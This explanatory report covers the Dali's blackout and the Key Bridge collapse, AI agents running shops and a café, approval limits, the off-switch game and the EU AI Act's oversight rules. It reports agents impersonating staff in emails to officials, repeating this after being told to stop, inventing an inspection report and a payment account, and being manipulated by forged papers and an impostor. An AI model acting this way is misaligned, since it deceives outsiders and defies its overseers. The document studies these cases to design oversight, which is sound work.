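The generators' fuel pumps also ran on low-voltage power, which came from the generators themselves. If a transformer failed, the generators could keep running for a while, but they would eventually stop unless the crew or an automatic system restarted the pumps.

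The refrigerated cargo system was on the high-voltage side, so during the first blackout the refrigerated containers would still have had power while the rudder did not.

### The loose wire

The transformer's high-voltage breaker opened if the small control current holding it closed stopped. This design was fail-safe for the electrical equipment, but a ship in a narrow channel needs a fail-operational supply, which keeps providing power after a fault.

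On one wire in the control circuit, the label sleeve extended too far over the metal tip, so the tip did not fit fully into its clamp. The tip probably rested against the clamp and carried current until something moved it. When the contact broke, the breaker opened as if an operator had switched it off, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

The crew had started using this transformer only the previous afternoon, after using the other one for at least seven months. Three days before the accident, they had completed a six-monthly inspection of the switchboard and reported nothing abnormal. The ship had thousands of similar connections, and checking them all by hand would have been slow and could have damaged some. The NTSB recommends infrared cameras, which might have shown the poor connection as a warm spot.

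Using the spare transformer more often might also have exposed the fault, but a short test probably would not have. The transformer had run for about 11 hours before the accident. When investigators ran it again in April, the same breaker opened after about two days the first time and five days the second. They found the wire only after the second failure.

### The changeover set to manual

In the dark engine control room, with alarms sounding continuously, the electrician worked out that the high-voltage side still had power. He closed the breakers by hand 58 seconds after the blackout. The NTSB considers this a timely response.

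The breakers also had an automatic mode, which would have connected the spare transformer in about 10 seconds, but the crew had left them in manual. Neither the shipbuilder nor the ship's operator, Synergy Marine, required either setting. At 8.9 knots, the ship would cover about 220 metres in the extra 48 seconds, nearly a quarter of the distance to the bridge.

Requiring a person to check before connecting a second transformer can make sense, because if a short circuit caused the blackout, connecting the second one may damage it too. But a designer can make the changeover automatic except when excessive current has opened the breaker. There was no short circuit on the *Dali*. When the same wire failed in April with the breakers in automatic, the spare transformer took over by itself.

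Even a 10-second blackout would have stopped the main engine. Its cooling pumps had stopped, and its safety system shut it down after 8 seconds to protect it from damage. The crew could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button on the bridge within 6 seconds of the alarm, but the NTSB calls it unrealistic to expect this in a blackout with many other alarms sounding.

The first owner had asked for the shutdown to meet the rules of a classification society, one of the private bodies that set and check engineering standards for ships, but then chose a different society whose rules did not require it. The engine's designer had not recommended it either. The shutdown protected the engine but endangered the ship. Without it, the engine could have kept running at about the speed the ship was already using, with the propeller pushing water past the rudder.

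Restarting took longer than restoring the electricity. The cooling pumps were set to start 45 seconds after low-voltage power returned, so the crew could not have restarted the engine until at least

$$58 + 45 = 103\ \text{seconds}$$

after the first blackout. That left 21 seconds before the second one. With the automatic changeover, they could have tried after 55 seconds.

### The fuel pump that did not restart

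The ship was designed with duplicate fuel pumps for its generators. If one failed, another would take over, and after a blackout the pumps would restart automatically as soon as power returned. For at least seven months, however, the crew had used a *flushing pump*, meant for clearing old fuel out of the pipes during maintenance, to supply fuel to two of the four generators. The flushing pump had no backup, and someone had to restart it by hand after a blackout.

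The ship was running on those two generators on the night of the accident. When the loose wire cut the low-voltage supply, the flushing pump stopped. It stayed off after the electrician restored the power, and the generators slowed as their fuel pressure fell. The control system then disconnected both, causing the second blackout.

Running two generators normally protects a ship against the loss of one. On the Dali, both depended on a single fuel pump, which depended on the transformer with the loose wire. In the layers-of-protection calculation, once the first generator had failed for lack of fuel, the chance of losing the second was close to 1.

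A third generator, on standby, got its fuel through other pumps that restarted automatically. The control system used it to restore high-voltage power within 3 seconds of the second blackout. Low-voltage power stayed off for another 29 seconds, until the electrician restored it, this time by connecting the spare transformer.

The crew used the flushing pump because the proper pumps and pipes contained old fuel that might have broken emissions rules or been contaminated by bacteria. The previous chief engineer estimated that cleaning them would take a few days and said he had no time. The flushing pump worked well as long as the power stayed on.

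The Dali had already lost power in port the day before the accident, because a crew member closed the wrong exhaust damper. A standby generator started and ran for about five minutes, then lost power because nobody had restarted the flushing pump in time. The ship sailed that night with the same pump in use.

Synergy had several chances to notice that the ship was using the flushing pump in place of the proper pumps. Its shore staff were in touch with the ship at least daily, and its inspectors usually spent a week or more aboard twice a year. An inspection report from August 2023 contained a photograph of the flushing pump's gauges showing pressure. In January 2024, the previous chief engineer copied a Synergy technical manager into an email saying that the proper pumps were not in use. The manager who inspected the ship told investigators that he had not known how the flushing pump was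 being used.

The shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, said that using the flushing pump "sacrificed both redundancy and automation", according to gCaptain. The company has an interest in blaming the crew, since the badly fitted wire dated from the ship's construction at its yard. But the NTSB also found this use of the pump inappropriate, and the ship's classification society said it would not have accepted the practice.

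### Which deadlines people could meet

If nobody regained control, the ship would hit the pier 249 seconds after the first blackout. Several shorter deadlines came first, each with its own process safety time:

| Task | Time available | Time people took | Time an automatic system would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore power before the engine shut down | 8 s | 58 s | About 10 s |
| Cancel the engine shutdown | 6 s from the alarm | Nobody did it | Not needed if the engine was set to keep running |
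| Restore the fuel supply before the generators failed | 124 s | 176 s | 10–58 s, as soon as power returned |
| Stop traffic before the impact | 249 s | 201 s | The bridge had no such system |
| Get the road workers to safety before the collapse | 262 s | Nobody warned them | The bridge had no such system |

The crew missed every deadline for saving the ship's power and propulsion, although the NTSB found no fault with the speed of their response. They could hardly have met the first two deadlines by working faster, but the case of the fuel pump is less clear. The third engineer had to go down two decks to reach the pump, yet he restarted it about 20 seconds after his colleagues sent him. Had they sent him when the power first returned, the pump would have been running about 80 seconds after the first blackout, probably soon enough to prevent the second. Most of the delay occurred before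 the crew recognised that the pump needed a restart.

The ship's automatic recovery was also too slow once. International rules require an emergency generator to supply power within 45 seconds, but the *Dali*'s took 70, and the electrician restored power 12 seconds before it did. The generator was designed to wait for a signal that the air damper on its radiator had opened, and that signal probably came late. In tests after the accident, the generator started on time. The NTSB suggests that such a generator could start while its damper is opening, with an alarm if the damper sticks.

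The NTSB says the automatic changeover would have given the crew more time, but does not say whether it would have saved the bridge. With that changeover, the proper fuel pumps and an engine that kept running, the Dali would have lost its steering for about 10 seconds. The ship was nearly straight in the channel when the power failed, so it would probably have passed under the bridge.

### The call that stopped the traffic

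The people steering the ship could do little. The second mate and the helmsman at first told the senior pilot that they had steering, although the rudder had no power. The helmsman took 47 seconds to report that the ship was turning the wrong way. The pilot later called for a tug, but the nearest was 16 minutes away. He ordered the crew to drop an anchor, and the chain began to run out about 10 seconds before the impact.

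His phone call was far more useful. One second after the power returned, while the crew were still trying to regain control, he told the pilots' dispatcher to have the bridge closed. The dispatcher rang the Maryland Transportation Authority 45 seconds later. The order reached the police at each end of the bridge after another 69 seconds, and they blocked the road 28 seconds after that. No traffic was crossing when the ship hit.

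When barges brought down a highway bridge at Webbers Falls, Oklahoma, in 2002, drivers kept going into the gap, and 14 people died. The *Dali*'s pilot foresaw that the ship was about to bring down the Key Bridge and knew whom to call. No system on the ship or the bridge would have predicted the collapse.

The dispatcher also helped by departing from his instructions, which told him to call the Coast Guard. While looking for the Coast Guard's number, he saw the Transportation Authority's and, following his earlier training, called the Authority first. His call to the Coast Guard ended 78 seconds after his call to the Authority. If he had called the Coast Guard first, traffic might still have been crossing the bridge when it fell. The pilots' association has since changed the order of the calls.

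Luck played a part too, because the police were there only for the roadworks. They did not phone the inspector on the bridge, although they had his number. One officer planned to drive out and warn the workers once a colleague relieved him. The police got their order 89 seconds before the collapse, and the farthest vehicles were 892 metres from a part of the bridge that stayed up. If passing on the warning and starting the engines had taken 30 seconds, those drivers would have needed to average

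$$\frac{892}{89 - 30} \approx 15\ \text{metres per second},$$

or 54 km/h. The NTSB concluded that they might have had enough time.

### Ships with nobody aboard

Some ships now sail with few or no people aboard, under remote or automatic control. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for them. The code applies to cargo ships and is not mandatory, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it came into force as a non-mandatory code on 1 July.

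*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, explains that an advanced draft of the code covered any autonomous or remotely operated ship, even one with a crew on board.

The IMO was due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan how countries will gather experience with the code. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

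The code sets goals and calls for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The *Dali* shows a weakness in that comparison, because it was a conventional ship and its engine shutdown met the classification standards of the time. A regulator could set more specific rules for narrow channels, for example that no single fault may stop the engine and that steering must return within 10 seconds.

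Like a driverless truck, a crewless ship needs a state to fall back on when it cannot continue, and the right one depends on where it is. In open water with no other ships nearby, it can usually drift for hours without harming anyone. Near a bridge, drifting is dangerous and anchoring may be too slow. The NTSB doubts that the *Dali*'s anchor would have made enough difference even if the crew had released it immediately. A crewless ship near a bridge therefore has to keep its engine and rudder working, at least at low speed.

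An escort tug could provide a fallback that does not depend on the ship's wiring. The *Dali* had released its two tugs 17 minutes before the blackout, as was normal in Baltimore. Keeping one until the ship had passed the bridge would have added expense and delay, and only a tug built for escort work can do this safely at speed. The expense and delay are easier to justify for a crewless ship, which has no electrician aboard to close a breaker.

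Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances*. This makes it clear who is accountable, but on a ship with no crew, a master ashore cannot send an engineer to restart a pump. Every recovery that the *Dali*'s crew made by hand would have to be automatic or remote-controlled.

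The master also needs information during a blackout. Three seconds after the *Dali* lost power, its voyage recorder stopped storing speed, heading and other data, because that part of the recorder had no battery. A crewless ship's sensors and radio link should have their own batteries, so that the master doesn't lose contact when the ship needs help.

A remote master with a working link could still warn people ashore, as the senior pilot did. The ship could also send an automatic alert straight to the bridge's operator. If the police had received one at the moment of the blackout and again taken 28 seconds to block the road, they would have had more than three and a half minutes left to get the workers off the bridge. Some false alerts would close a bridge for a few minutes, but that is acceptable if ships rarely lose power so close to one. Where no police are waiting, the bridge would need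 its own barriers and warning lights.

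## An AI agent running a shop, and which of its actions can be undone

The automatic systems described so far open valves, move crates or steer vehicles. An *AI agent* is a language model that can use tools such as email and a web browser, so it can do office work, including ordering stock and setting prices. Some of that work is easy to undo, so a person who doesn't stop a mistake in time may still be able to reverse it.

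### Project Vend

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose what to sell, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero.

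People still did all the physical work. Andon Labs' staff stocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

The agent found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell dangerous items, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account it had made up. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sells online for $15, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it said it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days.

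Anthropic later switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave the agent better tools. It could now see what each item had cost and collect a customer's money before ordering. It also had to check costs and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists this required check among the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The agent still could not pay for anything itself, so a person saw every purchase before it was made.

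That last restriction proved useful at another vending machine Andon Labs ran. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how someone copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to make the final purchase.

### A gift shop and a café

By April 2026, Andon Labs had opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate article reporting that the shop started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows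 that by December the shop was using a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Accounts differ on how much the agent decides alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, claims that it makes most of its decisions without human input. SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" all of them.

People were certainly involved in one serious decision. In August 2026, the agent recommended dismissing an attendant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

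Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with an agent based on Google's Gemini. AP (2026) reports that the agent bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered far too much bread on some days, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory. The agent lost all record of an old order when it dropped out of the text the model could process at one time.

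The agent often tried to reverse its mistakes by sending suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026), a software developer, objects that this wastes the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others.

### What it costs to undo each action

| Action | How to undo it | What may remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change a price | Restore the old price | Sales already made at the wrong price |
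| Order stock | Cancel before the supplier's cut-off | Nothing before the cut-off; unwanted goods and delivery fees after it |
| Make a payment | Ask the recipient to return it | The loss of the whole sum, if the recipient refuses or has disappeared |
| Throw away stock | Nobody can | The loss of the stock's whole value |

A sensible design rule is to let the agent act freely when an action is easy to undo, and otherwise to require a delay or a person's approval.

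A price change is easy to undo only if somebody notices a mistake soon. One of Andon Labs' vending agents announced a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders such as a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent estimated that filling the orders would have cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. Restoring the old prices would have taken seconds but would not have cancelled the orders. The agent cancelled them after someone asked whether the business could afford them, and it could do so because nobody had delivered the goods. A simple safeguard is to require approval before the agent sells anything below cost.

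Messages to outsiders are also hard to undo. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café's agent emailed the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. An email system that let the agent send under only one name would have prevented both, whatever the agent's instructions.

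When asked for a safety inspection report that did not exist, another agent invented one with a date and satisfactory findings. Someone in a food business might release stock based on such a record. The agent should therefore be able to read temperature logs and test results but not write them.

### Limits, stages, holds and rollback

An *approval limit* is the amount above which the agent must ask. Suppose that 2% of the agent's orders are mistakes, that a person who checks an order catches 80% of them, and that each check takes €2 of staff time. If a mistake would cost $L$, checking pays when

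$$0.02 \times 0.8 \times L > 2, \quad\text{or}\quad L > €125.$$

$L$ is the money the company can't get back, which may be much less than the price of the order. If a supplier will take back €1,000 of tins for a €50 fee, the agent can order them without asking. It should ask before buying €200 of fresh fish. A better model that makes mistakes in only 0.2% of orders could have a limit of €1,250. The company should measure the error rate before raising the limit, because a model can be better in general but no better at ordering fish.

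The agent also needs a daily limit. Otherwise it could place ten orders of €120 with one supplier and never have to ask.

*Staged execution* means trying an action on a small scale first. If a misplaced decimal point in a price costs each shop €300 a day, a chain that changes the price in all 100 shops loses €30,000 on the first day, compared with €300 if it tries the price in one shop first. This works for mistakes that show up quickly, but a chain that orders ten years' supply of mustard may not notice for months.

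A *holding period* delays an action so that someone can cancel it. If the bakery accepts orders until 4 p.m. and the agent drafts the order at noon, the baristas have four hours to correct it at no cost. The designer must also choose what happens if nobody responds. The bread order should go out, because a few spare loaves cost less than a day of lost sandwich sales. An order to destroy stock or a payment to an account the business has never used should lapse.

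*Rollback* returns things to an earlier state. Staff can restore thousands of prices from a saved list with one command. Outside the company's own computers, rollback usually means taking a second action to compensate for the first, such as a cancellation or a refund. To do this quickly, staff need a log of each action, the people it affected and the deadline for cancelling it. The log has to be separate from the model's memory because an agent can lose track of its own orders, as the café's did.

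### When approval becomes routine

Suppose an agent sends a manager 200 approval requests a day, four of them mistaken. If the manager has half an hour to review them all, that leaves nine seconds for each. If only ten involve irrecoverable losses and the agent handles the other 190 without approval, the manager has three minutes for each.

Besides time, another difficulty is that people get used to agreeing when 49 requests out of 50 are fine, much as the volunteers in the cockpit simulation stopped noticing the software's misses. Including context in the request can help. A manager may simply agree to "Approve 6,000 napkins?", but adding that this is 100 days' supply helps them judge whether the order is too large.

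Anthropic tried using an AI as the approver by giving the shop's agent a "CEO", another agent based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than discounts. Anthropic thinks the CEO shared many of the shop agent's blind spots because they used the same model. The two agents could not count as separate layers in a layers-of-protection calculation.

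Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* also tested the arrangement and talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). One reporter used forged board papers suspending the AI CEO's approval powers. The MacBook trick failed because the final purchase was made outside the chat, where the impostor could not reach it. Approvals should therefore go through a channel that customers cannot write to, just as a freezer's cut-out should be out of reach of the network.

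Andon Labs itself is sceptical of human approval. Its company profile, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, includes the line "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". That is a fair description of approval by a manager who has nine seconds per request. But human checks stopped the $5 MacBooks, and in 2025 Andon Labs planned to keep them for high-stakes actions until its models and controls were robust enough. In September 2026 it released a preview of Pion, a platform that gives agents email, phone and banking tools to run other people's businesses. A business using such a platform could ask its bank to enforce the payment limit, so that nobody can lift it by persuading the agent.

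### What it is worth to wait

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of wild land as their example. A developer who waits can still build next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. If useful information may arrive in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind risk.

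The same reasoning applies to a chilled lot that may have become too warm. Suppose it is worth €10,000 if sound, has a 30% chance of being sound, and would cost €500 to test. Destroying it at once gives up the full €10,000. If the owner tests it first and destroys it only if it fails, the average loss is

$$500 + 0.7 \times 10{,}000 = €7{,}500.$$

Testing saves €2,500 on average. It is worthwhile if the test costs less than the lot's value times the chance that the lot is sound, which here is €10,000 × 0.3 = €3,000.

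A shop can hold canned food for months while it waits for an expert's verdict, but chilled food loses value every day. If the lot loses €1,000 in value a day and the result takes two days, it will sell for only €8,000 if it is sound. The average saving from the test then falls to 0.3 × 8,000 − 500 = €1,900. If the result took longer than about eight days, the test would not be worth buying.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test, and waiting for a less accurate one may not be worthwhile. If the test passes 1 in 20 unsound lots, the chance that the owner sells an unsound lot is 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%. If selling it would cause €100,000 of harm, the expected harm is €3,500. This is more than the test saves, so the owner should destroy the lot immediately.

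An agent could safely put the lot on hold and book the test without asking, since a person can reverse the hold and the test costs only €500. Destroying the lot or releasing it for sale should need approval.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and wait for a decision. The robot's goal is to do what is best for that person, but it is uncertain what that is.

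Say the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth:

- **Act at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Drop the plan:** 0.
- **Ask a perfect judge:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the judge allows the action only when it is good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch, because a person who presses it provides information, as the test on the chilled lot does.

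Real people make mistakes. If the judge gives the wrong answer at rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1 - e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e.$$

Asking the judge is worth less than 0, the value of dropping the plan, when the judge is wrong more than about 43% of the time. If the judge approves everything, asking is worth −2, the same as acting at once.

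The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the judge has to be:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking pays if the judge's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot is sometimes right to withhold its off switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer the child one, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. But withholding it is dangerous if the robot is overconfident. An agent that is 99% sure when it should be 60% sure will act without asking, and lose 2 on average each time. The agent that offered a Cybertruck for $1 showed no sign of doubt. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about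 what the human wants.

When an action can't be undone, a company should therefore base the decision to ask for approval on how severe the loss could be, rather than on how confident the agent is. If the loss from the bad outcome in the table's last row were 2,000 instead of 20, acting at once would be worth −10.1, and asking even a mediocre approver would be worthwhile, as long as they were wrong less than about 33% of the time.

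### Food that spoils and mistakes that spread

When an AI agent asks before taking an irreversible action, the wait can cause harm, and with food it often does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that people may process information too slowly, as in stock trading that takes milliseconds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a more serious example, in which an AI managing a city's power grid defers to one person's decision to shut it down, and many people suffer or die.

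Slow approval caused trouble even in the vending business. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and when they did not respond for half an hour, the AI CEO wrote repeatedly in its notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis. An agent in charge of a cold store should have standing permission for actions that preserve the food, such as starting the spare compressor or moving pallets to another cold room. A person can reverse these actions later, with the loss of some electricity and labour.

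Effects can also spread before anyone rolls them back. Suppose an agent wrongly releases 1,000 packs of chicken to a group of shops, which sell 10% of the remaining packs each hour. If someone notices after one hour, 100 packs have gone. After five hours the number is

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.9^5) \approx 410.$$

The company can block the other 590 at the till, but it has to trace the 410 that customers took home, and some customers will already have eaten theirs. The company could fully reverse the release only until the shops began selling. A holding period is therefore most useful just before goods leave the company's control.

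### Measuring side effects

A table of permitted actions covers only what its designers thought of. Researchers have tried to give agents a general measure of side effects, to help them avoid large or irreversible changes that nobody had listed. The measure has to compare the world with some baseline, and each obvious baseline causes problems.

Measuring an agent's side effects by comparing the world with how it was when the agent started gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people want. *Penalizing Side Effects using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a simulated sushi bar. The agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it could not be undone.

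Comparing the world with what would have happened without the agent avoids that mistake but can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent earns a reward for moving food out of a failing freezer. Without the agent, the food would have spoiled, so after collecting its reward the agent can reduce its measured side effects by letting the food spoil. Krakovna and colleagues call this "offsetting". Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the reason for offsetting. However, an agent that has opened a freezer door then gets no credit for closing it.

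The designer must also decide how much each change matters. Throwing away a carton of yoghurt and throwing away a town's last tin of infant formula both remove one item from a shelf. A measure that weights them differently has to include information about what people value, which the designer had hoped to avoid specifying.

A shop can do without a general measure of reversibility, because most of its actions fit in a short table. If an agent has a browser and a bank account, the table should end with a row requiring human approval for any action not listed.

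## The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight

Andon Labs could decide for itself which of its agents' purchases needed a person's approval. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) makes human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as *high-risk*, which leaves out most AI in the food supply. The duty starts to apply in December 2027.

### What the overseer must be able to do

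The Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from its *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both.

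Article 14 then lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. In a cold store, the technician would need to know that the AI cannot detect a stuck temperature probe.

Point (b) is to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness does little to prevent it. The volunteers in the cockpit simulation knew the software would miss faults and still became complacent.

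Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools and methods are available for this.

Point (d) covers the overseer's ability to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Taken literally, this would undo the protection on a pasteuriser if AI decided when to divert the milk, because an operator could send underheated milk forward. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow a provider to offer an override in the safe direction only.

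Point (e) covers the ability to intervene in the system's operation, or to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The clause is about halting the AI system, not the machine it controls, so a freezer's stop button could turn off the AI and leave a simple thermostat to control the cooling.

None of the five points mentions time. The duty to make oversight effective arguably covers it, since a stop button can't help when a fault causes harm within eight seconds, as on the *Dali*. The article specifies how many overseers are needed only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

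### What falls on the company using the system

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's side. A company that uses a high-risk system must:

- give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- suspend the system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions;
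- report serious incidents immediately;
- normally keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in their workplace.

Article 26's requirement that overseers have "authority" matters in a cold store, where a night worker may see the temperature rising but have no permission to call out a contractor. However, the article sets no staffing level or response time and requires no drills. One person could oversee forty stores unless the provider's instructions set a lower limit, such as ten stores per person, which the deployer would then have to follow.

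The duty to suspend a dangerous system is also practical only if the company can work without that system. A distributor with no paper forms and no trained clerks would have to choose between breaking the law and stopping deliveries.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

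| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, a separate law on the safety of machines |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26, for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles, for AI in certain regulated products; also the new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | The Act's requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

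Other older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, not just the units already sold. If a provider sells the first unit of a listed system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14. This matters for long-lived equipment such as refrigeration controllers. In 2026, attackers were still finding controllers that Danfoss had phased out ten years earlier.

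### Why most of the food supply is outside

An AI system can be high-risk either because its use is listed in Annex III or because it is a safety component of a regulated product (or the product itself) that an outside body must assess before sale.

Annex III includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Val (2025), in *The EU AI Act and the Food System*, points out that food is missing. The omission is odd because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive that does cover the production, processing and distribution of food. Val argues that the list could have included food. The Commission can still add uses to Annex III without a new law if it shows that the risk is comparable.

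Adding food to the listed sectors would not make the AI in every cold store high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a listed sector is high-risk only if a national government has designated its user as a critical entity. The AI must also directly protect the infrastructure against physical harm, so software that only saves energy or money does not qualify.

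Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class just by adding a person to watch it. The draft also takes into account backup systems that would prevent the harm anyway. This gives companies a useful incentive to fit a hard-wired cut-out, because doing so may reduce their legal duties for the AI.

The line between high-risk and other systems is still hard to draw. Two of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* are almost the same. An AI system that looks for anomalies in power-grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it finds anomalies for an operator to check. The second system seems to be excluded partly because a person checks its output, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against excluding systems for that reason. The examples may change, since the Commission took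 comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

### A freezer, a robot and a stock list

Applied to three kinds of food and logistics equipment, the rules probably give these results:

| System | High-risk? | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration controller that learns when to defrost | No, if a separate cut-out prevents fires | No |
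| Warehouse truck whose AI brakes for people | Yes, if an outside body must assess it | Only through the Machinery Regulation |
| Software that allocates stock to shops | No, unless it also manages workers in certain ways | No |

The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so an ordinary refrigeration controller with a timer and a temperature limit is probably not AI under the Act. Val classes a sprinkler that turns on below a fixed soil humidity as regular software, and the same reasoning applies to a defrost timer. The Act would therefore have done little about the 2026 attacks, even if all its rules had been in force.

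A controller that learns from past door openings when to defrost is AI. Annex III does not list refrigeration, but a commercial freezer has a compressor and fans and generally counts as machinery. Since July 2026, the definition of a safety component has covered components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. A defrost program that can start a fire falls into the second group. It is high-risk only if an outside body must also assess it, which the Machinery Regulation requires for few kinds of equipment. That requirement probably does not apply if a cut-out protects against fire and the program only chooses when to defrost.

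The warehouse truck is a clearer case, because braking for a person is plainly a safety function. But whether it needs an outside assessment depends on how its software learns. The Machinery Regulation requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", which Val takes to mean that they keep changing while in use. On that reading, a manufacturer that trains a neural network once and then freezes it might not need an outside assessment. That would be a serious gap, because a frozen network can also fail to recognise someone crouching behind a pallet.

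Article 14 does not apply directly even to a high-risk truck. The July amendments moved machinery into Section B of Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to products listed there. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Tractors, lorries and ships' equipment were already in Section B, so Article 14 directly governs almost none of the vehicles and machines that move food. Val's conclusion that the Act matters most for farm vehicles and machinery predates this change.

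The EU's list of requirements that the Commission must carry over includes Article 14 but not Article 26. A manufacturer will therefore have to make a robot that people can oversee, but the AI Act will not require the warehouse to appoint a competent overseer. General EU law on work equipment does require employers to train the people who use machines.

Software that decides which shops get the last pallets of infant formula is neither machinery nor on the list. The clearest duty the Act places on companies using it is to support *AI literacy*, meaning their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July amendments weakened this duty, companies had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Now they need only take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level.

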